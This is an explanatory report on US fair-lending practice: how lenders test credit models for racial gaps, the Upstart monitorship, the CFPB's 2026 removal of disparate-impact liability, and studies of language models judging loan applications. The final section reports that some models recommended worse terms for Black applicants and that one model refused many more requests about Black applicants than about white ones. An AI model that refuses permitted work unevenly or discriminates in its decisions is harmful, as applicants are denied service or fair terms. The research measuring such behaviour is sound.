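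*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a median credit score of 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans, and the gap is already present before age 30. The average gap was only about 40 points among the mortgage applicants whom Bhutta and colleagues studied, presumably because many people with low scores never apply. They conclude that stricter enforcement against lenders can do little more to narrow the gap in refusals, and that better credit records might do more. They add that the differences in applicants' finances stem at least partly from discrimination elsewhere, for instance by employers.

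## Fair-lending teams at US banks

For decades, US lenders have employed people to look for such gaps. Since Congress passed the fair-lending statutes, most lenders have started using statistical formulas to choose borrowers, and checking those formulas has become a specialized job. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) give the first account of how people do that job. They think this work is probably the longest-running attempt to keep algorithms fair in practice.

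They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and employees of outside firms that work with lenders. They had approached more than 100 people, first through their own professional contacts and then through referrals, so the sample isn't random. It includes nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and people who agree to talk to fairness researchers probably care more about the subject than those who decline. Participants may also have described their employers too favorably, or left out what their lawyers would not want repeated. The interviews are good evidence of how the work is done at some large lenders and where it stalls, but they can't establish how common each practice is or whether approval gaps shrank as a result.

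### From a new model to a memo

Every participant who worked at a lender described a designated fair-lending team. When developers propose a new model, the lender first rates the model's risk, mainly by how directly it affects customers. A model that approves applicants or sets their interest rates gets the deepest review.

Reviewers then go through the variables, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They ask whether each one has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and calculate how closely it correlates with a protected trait. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables that developers may use, must discuss or must leave out. Checking each variable is manageable when a model uses only a few, but examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found car lenders whose models used more than a thousand. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory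 Highlights* (2025), these lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without asking by how much.

For the riskiest models, the team also tests outcomes. It calculates the adverse impact ratio for approvals. For interest rates, it can use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If one group pays 20% on average, another pays 19%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the result is 0.2. Lenders usually estimate race with BISG, as the audited online lender did. The method became the industry's standard after the CFPB published a paper on it in 2014. No comparable method exists for traits such as disability, and an engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders had little interest in developing one because regulators seemed satisfied with tests for race and sex.

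If the gap is large enough, many teams search for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Finally, someone writes a justification memo for the regulator. It describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, along with whether the search found a workable alternative and why the lender adopted or rejected it. The law has never required lenders to eliminate every gap, and lenders use the memo to prepare the defense that the model meets a legitimate business need.

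### Two ways to search

Most participants who discussed searching described drop-one analysis. The team removes one variable, retrains the model, records how the gap and prediction quality change, then restores the variable and repeats with the next. A model with 20 variables yields 20 candidates. The method works tolerably well when each variable carries distinct information. In large machine-learning models, other variables often supply much of the same information as the removed one, so the gap hardly changes. Drop-one analysis also never removes two variables together, although 20 variables have more than a million possible subsets. Several participants considered it obsolete, but a former regulator said that most companies go no further.

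A few lenders train thousands of candidates instead. They vary which variables they include, how they prepare them, and the settings that control training, such as how many splits a decision tree can have. A program measures every candidate's performance and gap, discards those that perform more than 1% or 2% worse than the original, and selects the one with the smallest gap from the rest. The models never use race, and the program uses it only to compare finished candidates. At one engineer's firm, the lawyers were satisfied with this separation. The lender should also check the selected model on new data, because some of the thousands of candidates will look fair by chance.

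*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains why a search for a less discriminatory model usually succeeds. Two models can each misjudge 3,000 out of 10,000 borrowers without misjudging the same people. Unless a model is already as accurate as the data permit, other models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so a developer who looked only at accuracy probably hasn't found the one with the smallest gap between groups. A developer can nearly always find a less discriminatory model, though finding the least discriminatory one is very hard. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case, adds that developers should compare different types of model before refining any one of them.

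The CFPB's examiners used free, publicly available software to build alternatives to models that credit card lenders were using, keeping each lender's type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to narrow racial gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original. The CFPB gave no figure for "about as well", and lenders disagree about what it should be.

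### One candidate under several tolerances

Suppose a lender tests its current model on 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Of the 10,000, 1,000 defaulted and 9,000 repaid. The model would have refused 700 of the defaulters (70%) and 2,700 of the repayers (30%). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), a common measure of performance, is the largest difference between those two percentages at any cut-off. If the lender uses the cut-off where the difference is largest, KS is 0.40. The model approves 70% of A and 50% of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.71.

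A search then finds a candidate model that approves 68% of group A and 58.3% of group B, which raises the ratio to 0.86. It rejects as many repayers as before but only 694 defaulters, so its KS is 1.5% lower, at 0.394.

| The lender's rule | Lowest acceptable result | Candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS may not fall | 0.400 | 0.394 | Reject |
| KS may fall by 1% of its value | 0.396 | 0.394 | Reject |
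| KS may fall by 2% of its value | 0.392 | 0.394 | Accept |
| KS may fall by one point (0.01) | 0.390 | 0.394 | Accept |
| Share of correct decisions may fall by 1% of its value | 69.3% | 69.94% | Accept |

Whether a model passes a "1% tolerance" can therefore depend on the measure and on whether 1% means a relative difference or one percentage point. The two models differ by six defaulters. If every loan were for $5,000 and those six people repaid nothing, the lender would lose an extra $30,000 on about $33 million of lending. It would also approve 166 more applicants from B and 160 fewer from A.

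Real lenders vary as widely. Participants told Black and colleagues of firms that measured performance by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the share of correct decisions, ranking ability or dollars lost. Some firms allowed no loss of performance. One outside adviser described developers whose original model had a KS of 0.5 and who would not consider alternatives at 0.49 or 0.48.

### Advice without authority

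The business side of the lender, not the fair-lending team, chooses the tolerance, usually after an ad hoc argument between people responsible for the model's performance and people responsible for fair lending. It also decides whether to use an alternative the team has found. An engineer described the team as a legal adviser whose advice an executive may ignore if the firm accepts the legal risk. Some staff fall back on persuasion, and one lawyer recalled asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing.

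Banks also separate the people who build models from the people who review them. Only the reviewers may see estimates of applicants' race, so that developers can't build race into a model. Some lenders also bar developers from seeing the test results, so the people who could fix a problem don't know where to start. One engineer described having to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. This may have been tolerable when a model was a short formula, but with large models it leads to weeks of back and forth, or to a second team having to learn the model from scratch. Another engineer gave this separation as one reason for quitting.

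Some lenders have begun to relax the separation by letting developers test for gaps, but only after they have finished the best-performing model. One lender gives its developers a tool that reports gaps without revealing anybody's race, but limits how often they may run it, since someone who ran it 150 times could adjust a model until the gap vanished. That lender treats repeated testing as an indirect use of race, though lawyers at the firm with the automated search approved a similar practice. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal risk. But compliance officers don't get into trouble for choosing the older method, even if it is less likely to narrow the gap.

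A lender may also take no responsibility for correcting bias because it decides there is nothing to correct. One institution compares the default rate its model predicts for each group with the group's historical rate, and considers the gap in approvals justified if the two match. This test would catch a model that exaggerated a group's risk, as the audited online lender's model apparently did for women. But, as with short credit files, a model can predict a group's average default rate correctly and still reject members who would repay. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that regulators have paid too much attention to equal outcomes and too little to how accurately models identify creditworthy people in each group. Comparing average default rates doesn't measure that accuracy and, like the profit test, ignores whether past discrimination helped cause the defaults.

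A lawyer at another bank said the bank often skips statistical tests when a model uses ordinary credit data, partly because the team would not know what to change. Yet ordinary credit data carry much of the inherited gap. The fair-lending statutes cover institutions that provide credit but, as Black and colleagues note, not the companies that turn these data into credit scores and sell them. A lender can therefore treat a purchased score as an accepted industry input, and the seller could search for a less discriminatory version but has no legal obligation to do so.

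### The dispute over Upstart's model

One argument about tolerance took place largely in public. Upstart is a US company whose machine-learning model approves and prices personal loans for partner banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data led to higher charges for people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed the finding. In December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, that the law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

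Before the monitor's testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. Because incomes can also reflect discrimination, it adjusted them so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, had the same average as other colleges. With these changes in place, the monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, although it could not test the combinations of variables that the model forms internally. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search. Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide result of decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

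In the third of its four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax focused on two candidate models, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measured performance with a confidential error score that covered both defaults and early repayments, with lower scores being better. To estimate how much the score varied by chance, the monitor divided past loans into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until it had tested on every part. The average of the five results had a standard error of 10 points, which means roughly that a new set of test data would give an average within 10 points of the first about 68% of the time. The monitor proposed accepting any candidate whose error was no more than 10 points worse than the original model's.

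| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Within 10 points | Yes | No |
| Within 20 points (the 95% range) | Yes | Yes |

Model 4 would have raised the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group, and it failed only because the monitor chose the 68% range over the 95% range. The two middle rows are estimates that assume the original model's forecasts were correct. The monitor doubted this because all three models predicted too many defaults. By these estimates, Upstart would have gained directly from either candidate model because it earns a fee on each loan, while the banks and investors who supplied the money would have borne the expected loss.

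Upstart objected to how the monitor compared the models. Suppose the original model's errors on five sets of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and a candidate's error is about 5 points higher on every set. The original's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the candidate's average of about 505 falls within the monitor's range even though the candidate did worse on every set. Upstart therefore compared the models set by set and tested whether the difference was distinguishable from zero. This is a better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a difficult set of loans raises both models' errors, and comparing them on the same set removes that effect.

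The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In one experiment, a candidate model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The experiment was not entirely clean, because later loans had also informed the choice of variables. Model 2 was also practically identical to the original at predicting only default, so there was little reason to think it would lead more borrowers to take loans they couldn't repay.

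That evidence supports Model 2 better than the 10-point rule does, because the rule depends on how precisely someone has measured the original model. The monitor calculated that with 15 test sets instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points and Model 2 would only just pass, although it would cost the investors just as much. A tolerance in dollars would avoid this problem, but both sides would have to agree on how many dollars a smaller gap is worth.

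Upstart did not adopt Model 2. It had replaced the original model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead. The final report, also titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It agreed to test each update for gaps and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back into training, but planned to use it mainly for ratios below 0.80 because of its cost. Upstart said its approach could reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor also warned that even elaborate testing can become "window-dressing" if candidates must match the original exactly.

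### Whether a lender must accept lower profits

A bank lawyer gave Black and colleagues the lenders' case: "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Upstart argued more specifically that it depends on other people's capital, and that investors will take their money elsewhere if loans perform worse than promised. In American Banker, its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, also cited the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders stopped caring whether borrowers could repay. This is a serious objection to any candidate model that is clearly worse at predicting default, because the extra defaults hurt borrowers too.

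But lenders tolerate similar losses for other reasons. Every model gets less accurate as the economy and the applicants change, and many lenders wait until performance has dropped by a set amount before they rebuild it. An outside adviser asked Black and colleagues why a firm that accepts a drop of 2.5% or 5% in that case cannot accept one to reduce a disparate impact. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders apply the same 5% limit to both. A loss accepted to reduce disparate impact may still cost the lender money. Delaying a rebuild saves the cost of rebuilding, and a model that starts out less accurate will also deteriorate from that lower point. Even so, a lender that accepts larger drops before rebuilding can't easily argue that a loss of half a percent would defeat its business purpose.

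The law has not settled how well a less discriminatory alternative must serve the lender's purpose. Under the official commentary on the federal credit rule, as it stood during the monitorship, the test was whether a less discriminatory method could "reasonably" achieve that purpose as well. Some courts have required alternatives to be "equally effective", and one court interpreted this to mean equivalent rather than identical. In 2022 the monitor knew of no court decision about a comparable search for models. Several of the interviewed practitioners wanted regulators to specify a number, but experts who spoke to American Banker feared that lenders would game it.

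### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Practitioners told Black and colleagues that they did this work mainly because of examinations. The federal employment regulator acts almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they were discriminated against. Financial regulators can inspect a lender without a complaint, order it to fix what they find, and refer the case for enforcement if it doesn't. A lawyer whose firm went through fair-lending examinations "all the time" said the firm searched for alternatives and documented the searches more to avoid an unpleasant examination than from fear of litigation. This makes sense, because an examiner, unlike a rejected applicant, can ask for everyone's files. Public penalties also helped, and one team used each new settlement by another firm to argue for higher standards at its own.

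Examiners could also order lenders to act, which a fair-lending team often could not. The CFPB's examiners built their own alternatives to the credit card models, then directed the lenders to search properly for alternatives, write down the business need each model served, and record why they chose one model over another. The CFPB reported that the lenders had begun to set up search procedures, but not that any of them had replaced a model.

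An examiner's approval can also discourage a lender from adopting better methods. Teams were reluctant to abandon drop-one analysis because regulators had accepted it, and switching to a better method might have invited questions about the old one. They put much of their effort into documents that would satisfy an examiner. Bogen, writing about the study in Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, concedes that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without supervision. The study's best evidence comes from comparing institutions. Every covered lender in the study had a fair-lending team, while such teams are much less dependable at companies outside the rules. This is good evidence that supervision leads to testing, but much weaker evidence that it leads to fairer loans.

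Supervision also depends on regulators choosing to use it. The CFPB published its findings on credit card and car lenders on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, according to lawyers on Troutman's *The FinReg Frontier*. Under the new administration, it announced in a memo that it would no longer conduct bias assessments based on statistics alone. Black and colleagues observe that this essentially ended its disparate impact reviews before it had changed any rule. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from the credit rule, and in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing the doctrine (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Later that month, two of the main bank regulators told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision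 procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. If examiners take the same approach to fair lending, lenders will have less reason to run the searches or write the memos describing them.

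## The 2026 withdrawal of the federal disparate-impact rule for credit

When CFPB examiners told credit card lenders to search for less discriminatory models, they relied on Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it re-enacted the statute and added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B, and the CFPB took it over in 2011.

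From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The idea came from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lending practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

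As Barocas and Selbst concluded, disparate impact is the main legal route against inherited bias, because usually nobody intends the harm. In the earlier example, the lender's search found a candidate model with a smaller gap and slightly worse performance. Under the effects test, a challenger could point to the gap and then to the candidate, and the lender would have to explain why the candidate wasn't good enough. If the law covers only disparate treatment, the challenger has to show that the lender used the original model in order to disadvantage group B, which is almost certainly untrue.

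### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective from July 21, removed the effects test. Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for one. An executive order of April 2025 had made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its rule that November, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. Under the new rule, neutral criteria can still break the law if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favor or harm a protected group. A lender therefore remains liable if it picks certain districts to keep out group B, but not if its model selects the same districts without the lender intending to exclude the group.

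The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. The old commentary covered "acts or practices" that might discourage a reasonable person on a prohibited ground. The new ban covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants, and only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Telling a retired person not to bother applying is still illegal, but decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement in themselves. The CFPB argues that the old wording made lenders afraid of lawful speech and of advertising aimed at underserved groups. It concedes that some people may now never hear about a loan. Unlike refused applicants, those people would not appear in the lender's records at all.

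### The dispute over the statute

The act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" "on the basis of" race and the other traits. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, relying heavily on wording about the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to refuse someone a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The employment statute in *Griggs* similarly covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The CFPB finds no such wording in the credit act and concludes that Congress banned only disparate treatment.

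Critics answer that the 2015 decision also covered the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" and has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could create liability. The credit act also has exemptions, such as one for asking about marital status, but they protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. This difference between the statutes is real, but the CFPB's argument depends heavily on the appraiser exemption.

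Critics also point out that courts set punitive damages partly by how far a lender's violation was intentional, and infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB suggests that this provision may instead distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. It could have answered better by pointing out that the act also contains duties a lender can breach by accident, such as the duty to tell a refused applicant why.

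The critics have a stronger argument from the legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress had that report when it reenacted the law's key words in 1976, which weakens the objection from some supporters of the withdrawal that the words were written two years earlier. The CFPB accepts that the legislative reports point toward an effects test but argues that they cannot make up for the lack of effects language in the text. It adds that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability based on legislative history alone.

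Critics also point to decades of agreement among regulators and to Congress's failure to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that it "strains credulity" to think everyone misread the statute for 50 years. The CFPB regards Congress's silence as weak evidence. By its count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the act and two more have assumed that such claims exist, but none of the four closely analyzed the wording. In the housing case, by contrast, the Supreme Court could point to nine appeals courts that had all accepted such claims.

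The CFPB also fears that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race in order to avoid racial gaps. The act forbids considering race, and the Constitution may too, so this objection would apply even if the act's text were unclear about disparate impact. Opponents reply that the agency gave no example of a lender doing this, and that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact liability under other statutes. The two sides can disagree about whether the automated searches at some lenders count as considering race, since those searches use race only to compare finished models.

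The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency that administers it. For this reason, one industry commenter wanted the CFPB to delete the effects test but not replace it with a contrary statement.

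### Special purpose credit programs

The act also allows special purpose credit programs, in which a lender keeps its usual scores and cut-offs but makes a separate offer to people whom its ordinary standards serve badly. Such a program may select people by a trait that lenders otherwise cannot consider. When the Federal Reserve wrote the rules in 1977, it gave the example of a program for impoverished American Indians. The lender could turn away everyone else, but could not favor men over women among the applicants who qualified. In 2022, Wells Fargo set aside $150 million to lower mortgage rates for Black customers.

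A lender that buys its scores from a vendor can run such a program without changing the vendor's model. If it lends to people the model would reject, it also gains repayment records that could help train a later model. But people outside the group cannot get the same terms, even if their finances are similar, and the lender has to charge less for loans or take on extra risk.

Before July 2026, a for-profit lender could offer a credit program to people who probably would not get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. They may still use age, religion, marital status or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each borrower would be refused credit because of that trait without the program. Worse terms no longer justify a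 program. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes this as a tighter threshold. Consumer advocates called it impossible to meet, because a lender would have to declare that it would otherwise break the law. The CFPB considers it appropriate to ask for that explanation from anyone seeking an exception to a ban on discrimination. The old rules still apply to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by law.

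The disagreement is partly about what these programs are meant to repair. The CFPB found no evidence of any credit market where, without such programs, people could not get credit because of their race. It reasons that 50 years of anti-discrimination law have changed lending, and that programs should address other obstacles directly, for instance by serving everyone in a poor district or everyone with little credit history. Opposing commenters described an obstacle that began with race and now appears in loan applications as low wealth. One cited federal housing subsidies between 1934 and 1962, only 2% of which went to non-white Americans. Under the agency's test, a refusal today for lack of savings would not count as a refusal because of race, even if the applicant lacks savings because of that earlier exclusion.

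The CFPB takes its standard for these programs from a 1976 congressional statement that they were for consumers who "would effectively be denied credit", although it discounted this kind of evidence on disparate impact. An industry commenter called this contradictory. The agency answers that the statute lets it set the standards for these programs, so it may use the history to guide its discretion, whereas on disparate impact it was interpreting the text. The distinction is fair, but the same history also describes the programs as a form of affirmative action, which the new rule largely ends for private lenders.

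Few borrowers used the programs. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about 15,000 mortgages made through them in 2023, or 0.8% of their purchases that year. A commenter counted 57,282 such loans from 2022 to 2024, with subsidies of $81.9 million, or about $1,430 a loan. The CFPB concludes that the harm to consumers as a whole will be small. The figures support this, but they also mean that few lenders were correcting past exclusion this way when they were allowed to.

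### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

Fair-housing groups and companies that sell bias testing, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. According to NCLC, they argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments and analyzed costs and benefits inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue it. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

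The Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations and the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts, challenging all three parts of the rule. The NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

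Other laws still allow some disparate-impact claims over credit. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home repairs. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the act allows them. The act does not cover credit cards, car loans or most personal loans. An applicant refused one of these can bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit act only by persuading a court to reject the CFPB's reading of it, but can also turn to state law. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, and NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong ones. Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its fair-housing law in May 2026, and Colorado has legislated more broadly on automated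 decisions.

Massachusetts had already used its powers against a lender over its model. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact. A model trained on such decisions can repeat the prejudices of the people who made them. The state also objected to Earnest's use of the default rate at an applicant's college, which it said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the public cannot tell how much the old decisions contributed to any gap between racial groups.

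### Whether lenders will keep looking for bias

Other federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against many nonbank lenders, including car dealers, stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, Berry reported. The CFPB's rule does not bind most car dealers, because Congress left their regulation to the Federal Reserve, so the FTC's decision removes a federal enforcer of disparate impact where the new rule does not apply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley.

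These changes to what regulators do matter because the practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed named examinations as their main reason for testing. There is much less evidence about how lenders have responded. The CFPB forecast that lenders might save money on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives, and that some consumers might be refused credit or pay more. It lacked the data to estimate the size of either effect.

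The CFPB expects the harm to be limited because lenders must still obey the Fair Housing Act and state law. A consumer advocate objected that the same laws would then limit the savings. The agency partly agreed, answering that lenders might not change their practices at all but would still save on examinations. Savings from dropping the tests and harm from untested models tend to rise and fall together, so the agency cannot count on large savings from dropping the tests while treating the harm as negligible.

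One commenter predicted that banks would keep their fair-lending programs because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. This is plausible for mortgages and for national lenders that use one model in every state, but less so for credit card or car lenders operating where state law has no effects test. Another commenter argued that lenders have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers anyway. They do have a reason to look for good applicants whom a model rejects, but they have less reason to look for groups it overcharges, as the audited online lender's model apparently overcharged women.

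Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The agency declined to add such guidance to the regulation, and elsewhere in the same document described such analyses as a constitutional concern. A cautious compliance officer could read that as a reason to test less, even at a bank that wants to know whether its decisions are biased.

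## General-purpose language models asked to judge loan applications

The lenders discussed so far used models trained on loan records, which an auditor who suspected bias could ask to see. When a lender uses a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to judge applications, the historical data are web pages, books, forum posts and government documents. Few of these are about lending, and the lender has never seen the collection, so it has no comparable records to examine.

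### How general text reaches a loan decision

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so the model does not learn directly from who repaid a loan. But if the text often mentions a group together with debt or crime, the model learns to associate them, which can affect its answer when a loan file mentions that group. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of desirable answers, partly to suppress such associations.

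Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suggest that these associations come both from prejudiced text and from text that reflects real differences in credit outcomes between groups. Their experiments could not cleanly separate the two sources. The training text also includes the fair-lending statutes, but a model may not follow them even if it can quote them.

To produce a decision, the model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a is the score for "approve", d is the score for "deny", and the lender allows no other answer, then

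P(approve) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵈ).

Suppose a borderline applicant has *a* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0. The probability of approval is then 52%, and the model recommends approval. If a name that the model associates with group B lowers *a* by 0.2, the probability falls to 48% and the model recommends refusal. For a strong applicant with *a* = 3.0 and *d* = 1.0, the same name lowers the probability only from 88% to 86%.

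Removing a protected trait from a language model's input is harder than deleting a column from a conventional model's data. A conventional model uses only the variables its developer chose, while a language model can respond to anything in the text, including hints of the trait such as a surname in an email address or the name of a college.

### A mortgage experiment with the models of 2024

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two stated races (Black and white) and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). The researchers supplied the credit scores because the public files omit them. In April 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, whether to approve the loan in each of the 6,000 versions and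 at what interest rate.

The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so being identified as Black lowered an applicant's chance of approval as much as losing about 120 points of credit score (0.085 / 0.043 × 61). The gaps were wider for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 percentage points for the interest rate at a credit score of 654. On a $334,000 loan, that rate difference adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

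Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by between 0.07 and 0.47 points. Approvals varied much more. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, GPT-4 showed no gap, and the smaller Llama 3 model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. In a real product, such refusals could delay an application even if nobody recorded them as denials.

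A lender would seldom state an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested names and cities. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 1.3 points and raised its interest rates by 0.10. When the researchers changed the applicant's city from the one with the smallest share of Black residents in each state to the one with the largest, interest rates rose by 0.06 and approvals showed no clear change.

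To check whether the higher rates reflected a real difference in risk, Bowen and colleagues used another 1,000 mortgages, all approved, with real credit scores and repayment histories. Black borrowers fell behind no more often than white borrowers with similar finances, and real lenders charged them about the same. When told the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers after the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the home's value. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference in repayment, but it does not support a penalty of that size.

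### Results from newer models

Tests of current models have not reproduced those large penalties for a stated race, and on average the gap has reversed. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average. Fourteen models gave Black applicants higher scores, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave them lower scores. White men without degrees averaged 75.87, the lowest of eight groups, and Black women with degrees averaged 2.94 points more. An earlier study, *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), also found that models favored African-American, female and younger people, with particularly large effects in finance.

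A three-point difference changes a decision only if the lender's cut-off falls between the two scores. All eight averages would pass a cut-off of 70, but at 77 the lowest would fail and the highest would pass. Chupilkin used a single financial profile, with a credit score of 680 and no missed payments, so the test cannot show what happens to weaker applicants, for whom the earlier gaps were widest. A reversal does not solve the legal problem either, because favoring a Black applicant over a white one with the same file is also disparate treatment.

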